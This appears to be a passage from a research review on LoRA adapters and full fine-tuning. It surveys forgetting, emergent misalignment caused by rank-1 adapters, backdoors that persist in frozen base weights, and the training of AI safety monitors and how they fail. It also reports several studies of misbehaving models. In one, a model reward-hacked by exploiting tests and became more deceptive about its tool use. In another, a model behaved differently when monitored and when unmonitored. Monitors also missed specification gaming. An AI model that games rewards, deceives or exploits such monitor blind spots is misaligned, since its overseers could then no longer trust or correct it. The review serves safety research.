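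For example, suppose a model gives three correct answers to a question with probabilities of 30%, 15% and 5%, and wrong answers the other 50% of the time. Reinforcement learning samples from these answers and makes the correct ones more likely. If it removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in the same proportions, their probabilities become 60%, 30% and 10%. Each has doubled, so the KL divergence of the new model from the old is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If SFT uses only the third answer as its target, and the model learns to give it every time, the divergence is log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 4.3 bits. Both models always answer correctly, but the SFT model differs much more from the original.

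Shenfeld and colleagues prove that a model that is always right has the smallest possible divergence when it keeps the proportions, as in the example. They also prove that policy gradient training reaches the closest such solution available to the model, under simplifying assumptions that neural networks do not strictly meet.

To find out what reduces forgetting in practice, they compared four methods on the chemistry task. Two, GRPO and a version that learns only from correct answers, trained on fresh answers from the model itself. The other two, SFT and a preference method that also learns from wrong answers, used text from other sources. Models trained with the first two methods forgot less. The advantage therefore comes from training on the model's own answers, not from learning from wrong ones.

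They then tested which measure of change best predicts forgetting. They trained a very small network to tell whether handwritten digits were odd or even, and measured how much it forgot about recognizing clothing.

| Measure of change | Share of the variation in forgetting explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original to trained model | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, trained to original model | 0.93 |
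| Change in internal activations (sum of squares) | 0.55 |
| Weight change, largest singular value | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

The size of the weight change was a poor predictor of forgetting, since some large changes caused no forgetting and some small ones did. Verma's finding that LoRA moved the weights seven times less is therefore weak evidence that LoRA preserves behaviour.

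For the language models, the R² for KL divergence was lower, at 0.71. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO diverged less and forgot less than SFT, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets was only 0.52, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. The paper estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, which would weaken the correlation, but some models that diverged more did forget less. A low divergence suggests less forgetting, but it can't replace testing the model's other abilities.

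None of this requires an adapter. SFT on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning caused as little forgetting as reinforcement learning did. In the digit task, SFT on labels that Shenfeld and colleagues chose to minimize the divergence caused even less. How much a model forgets therefore depends heavily on where its training answers come from, whichever weights the trainers allow to change.

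### Whether the adapter itself limits forgetting

Studies of SFT have compared forgetting under adapters and full fine-tuning more thoroughly. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), a model trained on programming instruction examples scored 0.414 on tests of earlier abilities after full fine-tuning and 0.509 after training with a rank-64 adapter. With mathematics examples, the scores were almost the same, at 0.559 after full fine-tuning and 0.567 with a rank-256 adapter. Lower-rank adapters generally led to less forgetting.

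*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both fitted the new task equally well, so LoRA did not forget less simply because it learned less. But at high learning rates, LoRA forgot more. The weight matrices of those LoRA models had acquired strong new directions that resembled none of the original ones, which the paper calls intruder dimensions. Shrinking these directions reduced the forgetting and left performance on the new task intact.

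*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) argues that LoRA's apparent advantage comes from comparing each method only at the learning rate where it learns best. Full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less at a lower rate. When the researchers considered a range of rates, they always found a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting.

Other adapters offer no clear improvement over LoRA. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six methods in twelve settings, and LoRA caused the least forgetting in nine. In one of the other three, LoRA caused the most forgetting because the learning rate chosen for it was unusually high.

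The learning rate thus matters at least as much as the choice between an adapter and full fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning therefore calls for some caution, because raising an adapter's learning rate to match the reward of full fine-tuning may also remove part of the protection that a lower rate would have given.

### Broad misbehaviour from a rank-1 adapter

Very small adapters can also change a model's behaviour far outside the training task. In emergent misalignment, a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. For example, models trained only to write insecure code have endorsed extremist politics and rule by AI.

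In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced this effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training it with SFT on bad medical advice. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to medicine and had a second model score the answers out of 100 for alignment and coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, with the coherence threshold used to exclude nonsense.

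With rank-32 adapters on all 336 attention and MLP matrices, 18.8% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 11.25% for rank-1 adapters on just nine matrices. The nine adapters have about 170,000 trainable parameters in total, roughly 800 times fewer than the larger set. A rank-1 adapter on a single matrix also caused misalignment.

It makes sense that one adapter can do this, given how it works. Leaving aside the scaling constant, a rank-1 adapter adds

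B(A · x)

to the output of its matrix, where x is the input, A is a row of numbers and B is a column. The product A · x is a single number. The adapter therefore always adds the same vector B, more strongly for some inputs than for others, which makes it a steering vector with an adjustable strength. Soligo and colleagues call A the "if" part and B the "then" part.

An adapter doesn't have to store a description of bad conduct if it can activate one that the model learned in pretraining. The original model already has an internal direction that can produce misaligned answers. Soligo and colleagues found it by subtracting a misaligned model's average internal state on good answers from its average on bad ones. Adding this direction to the original chat model made up to 50% of its answers misaligned. Removing it from the model with nine adapters cut misalignment from 11.25% to between 0% and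 1%, depending on the method. Removing the same direction from a model with 336 adapters, trained on different data (bad advice on extreme sports), cut misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5%.

This resembles the way tiny adapters improve performance in mathematics, and it means that a small capacity does not prevent broad side effects. The title of the group's follow-up paper, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), suggests that a narrow change may even be harder to learn than a broad one.

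Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect on the same model with risky financial advice, using a single rank-1 adapter in some runs and rank-32 adapters throughout the model in others, but they question how robust the effect is. They trained the model alternately on bad and good advice. At first, as few as 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model and even make it resistant to further bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and a second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again.

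Their results cast more doubt on claims about how suddenly misalignment appears and how easily it goes away than on the claim that a small adapter can cause it. They also found that StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests, gave no strong signal. The adapted models gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but their responses to harmful questions were largely unaffected, so a team that tested only for refusals could easily miss the change.

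Misbehaviour learned from one kind of request tends to spread more to the same kind of request in other subjects than to other kinds of request. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained adapters on bad answers to one of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing) in one of three fields (medicine, finance and sport). A model trained on bad tutoring in one field usually tutored badly in the others, but its critiques suffered less. Training on good answers from almost any combination of task and field brought misalignment close to zero, which is a more encouraging result than Rao and colleagues found.

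### Side effects under reinforcement learning

All the adapters that learned from bad advice were trained with SFT. Reinforcement learning could spread misbehaviour less, since it tends to keep a model closer to its starting point, but it offers no general protection. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment, not on adapters, in which a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family learned during reinforcement learning to cheat on programming tasks by exploiting the tests. As training went on, the model also became more deceptive about its use of tools, while a comparison model became less so.

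On-policy distillation is closer to reinforcement learning, because the model learns from scores on its own answers. Askin and colleagues took two copies of an aligned model and made one, the teacher, misaligned. The other copy, the student, answered harmless prompts, and the teacher scored each token. The student became misaligned too, more strongly than with SFT on the teacher's answers, although it never saw any text the teacher had written. Training on a model's own answers therefore does not prevent side effects when the scores come from a misaligned teacher. But a teacher's scores carry much more information than a single reward, so an ordinary right-or-wrong reward may not transmit a trait this way.

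An adapter's rank may matter little for such effects. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Natural Schemers* that a gap between monitored and unmonitored behaviour grew during reinforcement learning, and that the gap was about the same with LoRA adapters of rank 8, 16 and 32.

These studies make it plausible that an adapter trained on a flawed reward learns much the same unwanted behaviour as full fine-tuning would produce. A proper test would train both from the same model on the same reward until their scores matched, then compare them on unrelated tasks. Verma's comparison is the closest to such a test, and in it the side effects differed.

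### What a frozen base does and does not guarantee

Because the base model is frozen, a team can always get it back by removing the adapter. The adapter is also small enough to examine as a whole. One of Soligo and colleagues' rank-1 adapters has about 19,000 numbers (38 kilobytes in bf16), whereas full fine-tuning can alter any of the model's 14 billion weights.

An adapted model can behave differently from its base model even when all the original weights are frozen. In the experiments with bad advice, models adapted this way became broadly misaligned. An adapted model therefore needs its own tests, even if the adapter is tiny and its training task seems harmless.

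Freezing the base weights also preserves the model's faults. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) studied backdoors, hidden associations that make a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in its input. Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, but LoRA weakened backdoors less than full fine-tuning, which overwrites more of what the model learned earlier. Forgetting less is usually an advantage, but here it keeps behaviour that the team would want to remove. Even if an adapter suppresses a backdoor, the association remains in the base weights, and the backdoor becomes active again when someone removes the adapter.

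### What an adapter's weights reveal

An adapter is so small that an inspector might hope to tell what it does from its weights. The "if" and "then" reading of rank-1 adapters is a starting point. Soligo and colleagues recorded A · x for each of their nine adapters and used these numbers to predict what kind of answer the model was giving. They distinguished good medical answers from bad ones 69% of the time, and other pairs of categories at least 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Two adapters seemed to specialize in bad medical advice and six in general misalignment. Experiments that strengthened subsets of the adapters supported this division.

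This method requires running the model. Judging an adapter from its weights alone is harder. One check is to compare the adapter's B vector with a direction known to cause misalignment. For the single rank-1 adapter that misaligned the model, the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.04. Two random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.014, so the match is slightly better than chance but far too weak for this check to flag the adapter. The changes that the two vectors caused further on in the model were more alike, with a similarity of 0.42.

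Watching the adapter during training was also unreliable. Earlier work had reported that the direction of a rank-1 adapter turns suddenly when misalignment emerges. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn around step 200 of the first round of training, but not in later rounds, and found no consistent link between these signals and the model's behaviour.

In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Paul trained some on good answers with SFT and others with DPO on reversed preferences, so that they favoured either harmful or unhelpful answers. Paul built a third group directly from steering vectors, without training. Paul then tested whether a simple classifier could tell the groups apart from the singular values of each adapter's ΔW and the directions of its strongest components.

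It distinguished every pair of groups with an AUC of 1.00. This included the adapters that favoured harmful answers and those that favoured unhelpful ones, although these two groups had the same training method and settings.

These results are less impressive than they look. The good adapters came from SFT and the bad ones from DPO or steering vectors, so a classifier could separate them by recognizing the method, without detecting anything harmful. The comparison between harmful and unhelpful preferences avoids this problem, but its test set had only five adapters. All the DPO adapters also used the same random seed and training sets of just 200 examples. They differed mainly in how long they were trained, so the classifier may have learned to recognize two particular training runs.

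A weight monitor trained to recognize bad DPO adapters failed completely on adapters built from steering vectors. It gave every one of them a lower risk score than every DPO adapter, an AUC of 0, even though they left the model unable to write coherent text. Paul concludes that such a monitor can be relied on only for DPO adapters. The study included no adapters trained with policy gradient methods.

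The classifier's risk score, based on the adapter weights, correlated moderately with the rate of compliance with harmful requests (0.72 across 24 adapters). Models with the harmful-preference adapters complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for the good adapters. The adapters that favoured unhelpful answers also got high risk scores, but models with them complied with only 15.3% of harmful requests. The classifier correctly detected unusual training, but only running the models showed which kind had made them more willing to help with harmful requests.

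## Monitors and safety classifiers trained with adapters

A monitor's output can be much simpler than a solution to a mathematics problem. It may be a single token, such as 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, or a score that follows some reasoning. Several groups have trained such monitors with adapters, mostly by SFT, and their results are more relevant to monitoring than the mathematics experiments are.

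### Training on a single token

The most detailed study comes from Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* They attached rank-32 LoRA adapters to every attention and MLP matrix of Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. Each training example contained a question, a transcript and the answer 1 or 0, and the model learned only from the answer token. The monitor's score is the probability of answering 1, as a share of the two permitted answers:

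P(1) / (P(1) + P(0))

They used five datasets:

| Dataset | Examples | What the monitor has to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber harm | 50,000 | A user seeking help with hacking, fraud or similar attacks |
| Chemical harm | 50,000 | A user seeking help with causing chemical harm |
| ControlArena | 4,000 | An agent taking a dangerous action that nobody requested |
| IMDB | 25,000 | A positive film review (an unrelated task, for comparison) |
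| Covert reasoning | 1,500 | Reasoning about a biology question that also hides work on a mathematics problem |

The ControlArena transcripts come from Storf and colleagues and cover four environments. Martin and Roger trained on two of these and tested on the other two.

A monitor trained only on cyber harm improved on unseen agent environments by 75% as much as one trained directly on agent transcripts. Mixing the two kinds of data also worked, and adding more cyber examples still helped when they outnumbered the agent transcripts 14 to 1. This transfer is useful because examples of misbehaving agents are much harder to collect than harmful requests.

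### Reasoning monitors and reinforcement learning

Qwen3 models can also reason before they answer. In this mode, the monitor finishes its reasoning with a score from 0 to 100. Training the 8B model on single-token answers about cyber harm raised its AUC in reasoning mode from 0.84 to 0.94, although the training data contained no reasoning.

To find out why, Martin and Roger had the monitor reason about each agent transcript eight times. Before training, it identified the agent's hidden side task in only some attempts. After training, it identified the task in nearly all of them, and was more likely to give a high score when it did. Its scores for harmless transcripts rose slightly but stayed well below 50.

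Martin and Roger also trained the reasoning monitor with reinforcement learning, again through an adapter. Each step used 128 transcripts with eight sampled answers each. An answer received a reward if its score fell on the correct side of 50, and the software dropped any transcript whose eight answers all received the same reward. This monitor was about as accurate as the one trained only on single tokens. The best monitor came from single-token training followed by reinforcement learning on the same transcripts. They did not tune the reinforcement learning much, so a better set-up might have outperformed single-token training.

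The monitor also improved without any correct labels. Martin and Roger had it label the transcripts in reasoning mode, trained it to give those labels as single-token answers, and repeated this five times. Its accuracy approached that of a monitor trained on the true labels. Much of the improvement must therefore come from the model making better use of what it could already work out, as with the tiny adapters in mathematics.

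### How many bits the labels carry

The argument that a reward carries at most one bit applies equally to a yes-or-no label. Let p be the probability that the monitor answers 1, and let y be the correct label. If nearly all the probability is on the two permitted answers, the SFT gradient for one transcript is

(y − p) ∇z, where z = log(p / (1 − p))

Suppose p = 0.8. The gradient is 0.2∇z if the label is 1 and −0.8∇z if the label is 0. The transcript and the current weights determine both possible gradients, and the label only selects one of them, so it adds at most one bit of information.

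The 50,000 cyber harm labels therefore contain at most 50,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on all the attention and MLP matrices of Qwen3-8B has about 2.7 million trainable parameters. At the rate that Tan and colleagues measured, that is enough to store roughly 5 million bits, about 100 times what the labels contain. Martin and Roger's rank-32 adapter has 32 times as many parameters as the rank-1 adapter.

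One step of their reinforcement learning could reveal at most 128 bits about the labels, one for each transcript. The step produced up to 128 × 8 = 1,024 binary rewards, but all eight rewards for a transcript depend on the same label. Anyone who knows the monitor's score and whether it earned a reward can work out the label, so the other seven rewards add no information. Repeated passes over the data add none either, so training on all 4,000 ControlArena transcripts could reveal at most 4,000 bits about their labels, however long the run.

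Yes-or-no labels thus carry little information, whichever method the trainers use. Thinking Machines Lab contrasted the one bit per episode in reinforcement learning with the signal from every token in SFT. That contrast disappears for a monitor that learns a single answer token, so the case for a small adapter is as strong under SFT as under reinforcement learning.

For a single-token monitor, reinforcement learning and SFT move the weights in the same direction on average. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average policy gradient is the SFT gradient multiplied by the probability that the monitor already gives to the correct answer. When that probability is 5%, the average policy gradient is a twentieth the size of the SFT gradient, so reinforcement learning corrects confident mistakes slowly. It may have an advantage for monitors that reason, because it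 can reinforce useful reasoning directly.

As with rewards, the bound applies only to information about the labels, so an adapter can still learn accidental features of the transcripts, including a rule that fits every label but differs from the one in the prompt.

### Monitors that stop following the prompt

Martin and Roger found two failures of this kind. In one, which they call "overflowing", the monitor flags more than the prompt asks for. After being trained to answer whether a transcript showed a cyber attack, the monitor also began to flag chemical harm and misinformation when asked the same question. All the harmful examples in training were cyber attacks, so the labels were consistent with detecting either cyber attacks or harm in general.

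They call the other failure "sticking". When they showed a monitor trained on harmful requests similar requests and asked whether the user was French, it kept answering yes to the harmful ones, although the original model had answered correctly. Sticking depends on the new transcripts resembling the training data, which is why it did not impair the transfer from cyber harm to agents.

Standard tests may not reveal these problems. The 8B model scored 0.854 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, before training on 42,000 cyber harm examples and 0.856 after. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, was unchanged.

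Further training on ordinary instructions largely corrected both failures and only slightly reduced accuracy on the original monitoring task. Martin and Roger generated the answers for this stage with the same Qwen model, so that it would not also have to learn another model's style.

The order of training matters because a monitoring example has only one answer token. In one experiment, Martin and Roger combined 3,000 monitoring examples with 200,000 instruction examples, which averaged 4,000 answer tokens each and totaled about 800 million. The usual loss averages over tokens, so the monitoring labels had almost no influence in a mixed batch. Training on all the monitoring examples first avoided this, and most of the benefit remained after the much longer instruction stage. Giving the monitoring tokens 125 times their normal weight also helped.

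A team that uses a separate adapter for each fixed monitoring question may never encounter sticking. Sticking matters more for a general monitor whose operators expect to change the question as new threats appear.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same safety task

Martin and Roger used only adapters, so their results don't show whether full fine-tuning would have done better. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) compared the two on a related task, deciding whether a user's prompt is safe. They trained with SFT on 29,095 prompts from the human-labeled dataset Aegis 2.0 and tested on 1,709 others.

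The two models are small, with about 400 million parameters each, and were pretrained on the same data. One is an encoder, in which each token can use information from the whole text, while the other is a decoder, which limits each token to earlier ones, as in an ordinary chatbot. The rank-16 adapter has 8.1 million trainable parameters, about a fiftieth of the number in the full model.

The models answered in three formats. In the first, a classification head, which is a small new layer, turns the model's internal state into scores for "safe" and "unsafe". In the second, a generated verdict, the model writes one of those two words. In the third, the model also writes a one-sentence reason after the verdict. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe prompts and the accuracy on unsafe ones.

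| Model and answer format | Learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, classification head | conventional | 82.57% | 84.63% |
| Encoder, classification head | tuned | 84.45% | 84.07% |
| Decoder, classification head | conventional | 78.0% | 80.8% |
| Decoder, generated verdict | conventional | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | conventional | 82.7% | 82.6% |

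Each figure is an average over 15 training runs, or nine for the format with reasons. The conventional learning rates were 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. Alderete and colleagues then tried six rates for each method on the encoder and chose between them using separate validation data. Each method did best at a quarter of its conventional rate. At these rates, LoRA led by 0.37 points, well within the two-point margin they had set in advance for calling the methods equivalent.

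The conventional learning rates differed by the usual factor of ten, but both were too high. This lowered LoRA's validation score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. The adapter's scaling may be partly responsible for LoRA's larger drop. Alderete and colleagues divided α by the square root of the rank, which multiplied BA by 16 instead of the usual 4, so a given learning rate produced larger changes to the model.

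This search did not cover the decoder, so its gaps of 2.7 to 2.8 points may also come from the learning rate. Halving LoRA's learning rate raised its accuracy with generated verdicts by 1.67 points, more than half of the gap. But a better rate might have helped full fine-tuning too.

### Why writing a reason helped the adapter

Training the decoder to give a reason after its verdict improved LoRA by 4.0 points and full fine-tuning by about 1.3. The reason comes too late to affect the verdict when the monitor is in use, so the benefit must come from what the weights learn in training. Part of LoRA's improvement may only reflect the poor learning rate in the runs without reasons.

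To see what made the difference, Alderete and colleagues replaced the reasons in LoRA's training data and measured the accuracy of the verdicts:

| Text after the verdict in training | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.7% |
| The same fixed sentence every time | 78.2% |
| A reason written for any other prompt | 80.3% |
| A reason written for another prompt with the same label | 81.1% |
| The reason written for this prompt | 82.7% |

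Extra length alone did not help, and the benefit was greatest when the reason matched the prompt. This fits the idea that a yes-or-no label carries little information. A relevant sentence can indicate which features of a prompt matter, which the model would otherwise have to learn from the label alone.

LoRA caught up when the target was richer, although Alderete and colleagues had predicted that it would fall further behind. A richer target could strain a small adapter, but this one had enough capacity. The reasons averaged 34 tokens each, or about a million tokens in total. At roughly one bit per token, they contained about a million bits, while the adapter could store around 16 million at two bits per parameter.

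### Prompts unlike the training data

The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning mattered less than whether the test prompts resembled the training data. Alderete and colleagues also compared their trained models with Ministral 3 8B Instruct, which is about twenty times larger and received only a written instruction. On the Aegis test prompts, the larger model scored 77% to 79%, about the same as the weakest trained models and below the others.

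On WildJailbreak, which includes prompts designed to evade safety measures, the larger model scored 73% to 78% and the trained models scored 55% to 70%. On OR-Bench prompts that look harmful but are not, the trained models wrongly flagged 27% to 66%, compared with 2% to 3% for the larger model. Changing the threshold for flagging prompts would not solve this, because the trained models with classification heads were also less reliable at ranking unsafe prompts above safe ones.

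Fully fine-tuned models also made these errors. The fully fine-tuned encoder wrongly flagged 27% of the OR-Bench prompts and the LoRA encoder 38%, but both were trained at the conventional learning rates that put LoRA at a disadvantage. Decoders trained to give reasons wrongly flagged 34% after full fine-tuning and 29% with LoRA. These rates varied widely between training runs, so the differences are not reliable.

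### Kinds of misbehaviour missing from training

A monitor may also encounter kinds of misbehaviour that were absent from its training data. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,010 test cases, half of them harmless. It covers safety violations, sycophancy and bias (such as changing a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one), and specification gaming, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is defined or scored.

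One study trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct as a monitor, using SFT and a rank-16 adapter on up to 153,581 examples. After training on unsafe code, the monitor missed no unsafe code, down from 59% before training, and wrongly flagged only 3% of safe code. But it missed 86% of specification gaming in programming tasks, up from 49% before training. Training on the full dataset, which contained no specification gaming, also raised the share missed, to 70%.

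Yang and colleagues conclude that the training generalizes poorly. Their results for the larger Qwen3-8B suggest that part of the problem is where the monitor's threshold lies. The table shows how often the monitor flagged cases in the test of specification gaming in code.

| Adapter's training data | Gaming flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 46.6% | 10.1 |
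| Unsafe code | 10.1% | 1.0% | 9.1 |
| Answers to harmful questions | 55.7% | 19.1% | 36.6 |
| Sycophantic answers | 84.8% | 79.0% | 5.8 |

Before training, the monitor was barely better at this task than random flagging, which would give a difference of zero. After training on unsafe code, it missed far more gaming but also raised far fewer false alarms, so it distinguished the cases about as well as before. After training on answers to harmful questions, it improved, catching almost the same share of gaming while raising less than half as many false alarms. Training on sycophantic answers made it flag nearly everything.

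The AUC would separate these two effects, but the monitors gave only yes-or-no answers. The choice of training data matters, and Martin and Roger's 75% transfer from cyber harm to agents may not extend to other pairs of tasks. Yang and colleagues did not try full fine-tuning, so their results don't show that the adapter caused the failures. The adapter had around 200 trainable parameters per label, so it is unlikely to have run out of capacity.

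### Rank-1 adapters that read a model's internal states

Some monitors read a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, in addition to the text itself. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) built such monitors from rank-1 adapters. The adapter stays off while the model handles the user's request. It then switches on, and the same model answers a yes-or-no question about what it has just done. For an input h, the output of an adapted matrix is

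(W + m(α/r)BA)h

where m is 0 during the original conversation and 1 afterwards. The adapter therefore cannot alter the behaviour it monitors, but it can draw on the model's stored internal states from the conversation.

In the main experiment, the model judged whether the writer of a forum post had been in the wrong, after the user hinted at an answer. The monitor had to determine whether the model would have answered differently without the hint, which the researchers knew from also running each case without it. They trained on about 6,900 to 8,100 examples per model, with adapters on only three of the attention matrices in each layer.

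| Model | AUC with no training | AUC from the answer's probability | AUC of the rank-1 monitor | AUC of a rank-1 monitor given the text afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The rank-1 monitors did very well, but a much simpler method came close. It only measures how strongly the model preferred the hinted answer to the alternative, since a weak preference suggests that the hint changed the answer. The last column shows results for monitors that were given the conversation as a quoted transcript, without access to the original activations. They did nearly as well, so most of the benefit came from training the adapter, not from reading those activations.

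A second task was harder for the simple method. An agent reviewed proposed changes to a program, and an instruction hidden in the material told it to accept them. The monitor had to predict whether the agent would otherwise have rejected the change. On Qwen3-14B, the rank-1 monitor had an AUC of 0.94 and the simple method 0.56. On Gemma-4-12B, the rank-1 monitor had 0.80 and the simple method 0.82. Oldfield and colleagues suspect that about 2,600 training examples were too few for this monitor.

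Monitors of rank 1, 2, 4 and 8 were trained on Qwen3-14B for the hint task, with three runs each, to test whether rank 1 was too small. Accuracy rose only slightly with rank. This is unsurprising, since the rank-1 adapter already has about 900,000 trainable parameters to store the information in its 7,900 training labels, more than 100 parameters per label. The small improvement at higher ranks may come from easier optimization or from more flexible changes to the matrices.

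These experiments did not test full fine-tuning, because the researchers needed the original model to stay fixed so that every monitor would predict the same model's behaviour.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have trained the same monitor with reinforcement learning both through an adapter and with every weight trainable. Alderete and colleagues compared the two approaches only with supervised fine-tuning, while Martin and Roger used reinforcement learning only with adapters.

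Other groups have trained safety classifiers with reinforcement learning, but made different comparisons. *ProGuard* (2025) used GRPO to train a classifier for text and images, and compared it with existing classifiers. *GSPR* (2025) compared SFT, PPO and GRPO for a classifier that reasons about safety rules. PPO did about as well as GRPO, but SFT alone did poorly, both at separating safe from unsafe text and at naming the type of harm. Martin and Roger found instead that single-token SFT did about as well as reinforcement learning, so how much reinforcement learning helps monitors probably depends on the task and on how well each method is set up.

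Comparing published classifiers cannot isolate the effect of using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. Alderete and colleagues point out that in two earlier studies, the LoRA classifiers and the fully fine-tuned ones had different base models and training data.

The indirect evidence, from reinforcement learning in mathematics and from SFT on prompt safety, still favours adapters. No one has yet tested whether a monitor trained with reinforcement learning through an adapter would catch as many bad cases at a very low false-alarm rate, or whether it would make the same mistakes on unfamiliar transcripts.

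## What training a monitor through an adapter costs

Training a monitor through an adapter takes far less memory than full fine-tuning and up to a third less arithmetic. An adapter hardly changes the cost of sampling answers, labelling transcripts or testing the finished monitor, but it makes running many monitors on one server much cheaper. In a typical run, the choice between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning affects the total cost more than the choice between an adapter and full fine-tuning.

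### Memory

In ordinary mixed-precision training, each trained weight takes about 16 bytes: two for the bf16 weight, two for its gradient, four for the 32-bit master copy and eight for Adam's two running averages. A frozen weight takes only two bytes. A rank-256 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 0.70 billion weights, according to Thinking Machines Lab, so a rank-32 adapter has about 87 million.

| Memory for an 8B model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 32 |
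|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | none | 16 GB |
| Trained weights, gradients and optimizer | 128 GB | 1.4 GB |
| Total before activations | 128 GB | 17.4 GB |

*LoRAFusion* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts the total memory needed to train a model with 70 billion weights at 1,120 GB for full fine-tuning and 142 GB for a rank-16 adapter.

Training also stores activations for the backward pass, and an adapter does little to reduce them. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) measured a peak of 30 GB when training a LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B on one text of 1,024 tokens, so activations took up roughly 13 GB. DoRA, a LoRA variant, needed 53 GB. *FedQuad* (2025) found that activations account for most of the memory in LoRA training.

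Activation memory is a bigger problem for monitors because they often read long transcripts. At the same rate, a transcript of 10,000 tokens would need about 127 GB for activations, bringing the totals to about 255 GB for full fine-tuning and 144 GB for LoRA. LoRA's advantage would then be much smaller than in the first table. Trainers usually reduce activation memory by storing only some activations and recomputing the rest, which can require as much as one extra forward pass.

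### Arithmetic per token

Most of the arithmetic in training is multiplication by weight matrices. For an N by N matrix W with input x and output y, and an adapter of rank R, Thinking Machines Lab counts the following multiplications per token.

| Step | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, y = Wx | N² | N² |
| Backward pass, gradient for x | N² | N² |
| Backward pass, gradient for W | N² | none |
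| Forward and backward passes through A and B | none | 6NR |
| Total | 3N² | 2N² + 6NR |

LoRA skips only the gradient for W. It still computes the gradient for x, which is needed to train the adapters in earlier layers. With N = 4,096 and R = 32, the adapter's arithmetic is under 5% of N², so LoRA does 68% as much arithmetic as full fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning also has to sample each answer, which takes another N² per token. The totals are then 4N² for full fine-tuning and about 3N² for LoRA, so the compute saving falls to a quarter. A KL penalty requires one more forward pass, through the original model, which reduces the saving to a fifth. But LoRA saves memory here, because switching off the adapter gives the original model, so there is no need to store a second copy.

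This count leaves out the work of comparing tokens in the attention layers, which is the same for both methods. In a model shaped like Qwen3-8B, that work adds about 18% to the forward pass for a 10,000-token text, which lowers LoRA's saving in training compute from 33% to about 28%.

### Measured training time

Reducing arithmetic does not always reduce training time. Zhu and colleagues found that adding a LoRA adapter to a frozen 4,096 by 4,096 layer lowered throughput by about 40% in the forward pass and 36% in the backward pass. The adapter's matrices need little arithmetic, but the GPU has to read and write large arrays of activations again for each small operation. Ranks 16 and 32 ran at nearly the same speed, so choosing a lower rank saves little time.

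If each N² step takes one unit of time, these slowdowns bring LoRA to about 3.2 units, compared with 3 for full fine-tuning, so the theoretical saving disappears in a layer of this size. Zhu and colleagues wrote software that combines the small operations and runs 1.27 times as fast on average, which would bring LoRA down to about 2.5 units.

In other measurements, LoRA was sometimes slower than full fine-tuning and sometimes faster. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (Ko, 2025) timed three models with 0.3 to 1.5 billion weights and found that LoRA's forward and backward passes took 11% to 47% longer than those of full fine-tuning. These times exclude the optimizer's update, which is slower when every weight changes. On RoBERTa-large, a small encoder, *FedQuad* found that LoRA reduced the time per batch from 1,002 to 699 milliseconds, close to the one-third reduction expected in theory. A team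 therefore can't count on a faster run without timing its own software.

### A worked example

Suppose a team trains an 8-billion-weight monitor on 4,000 labelled transcripts, about as many agent transcripts as Martin and Roger used. Each transcript is 10,000 tokens long, and the team uses each one once. With SFT, the monitor learns a single answer token per transcript. With reinforcement learning, it writes eight 500-token answers per transcript, and each answer goes through training together with its transcript.

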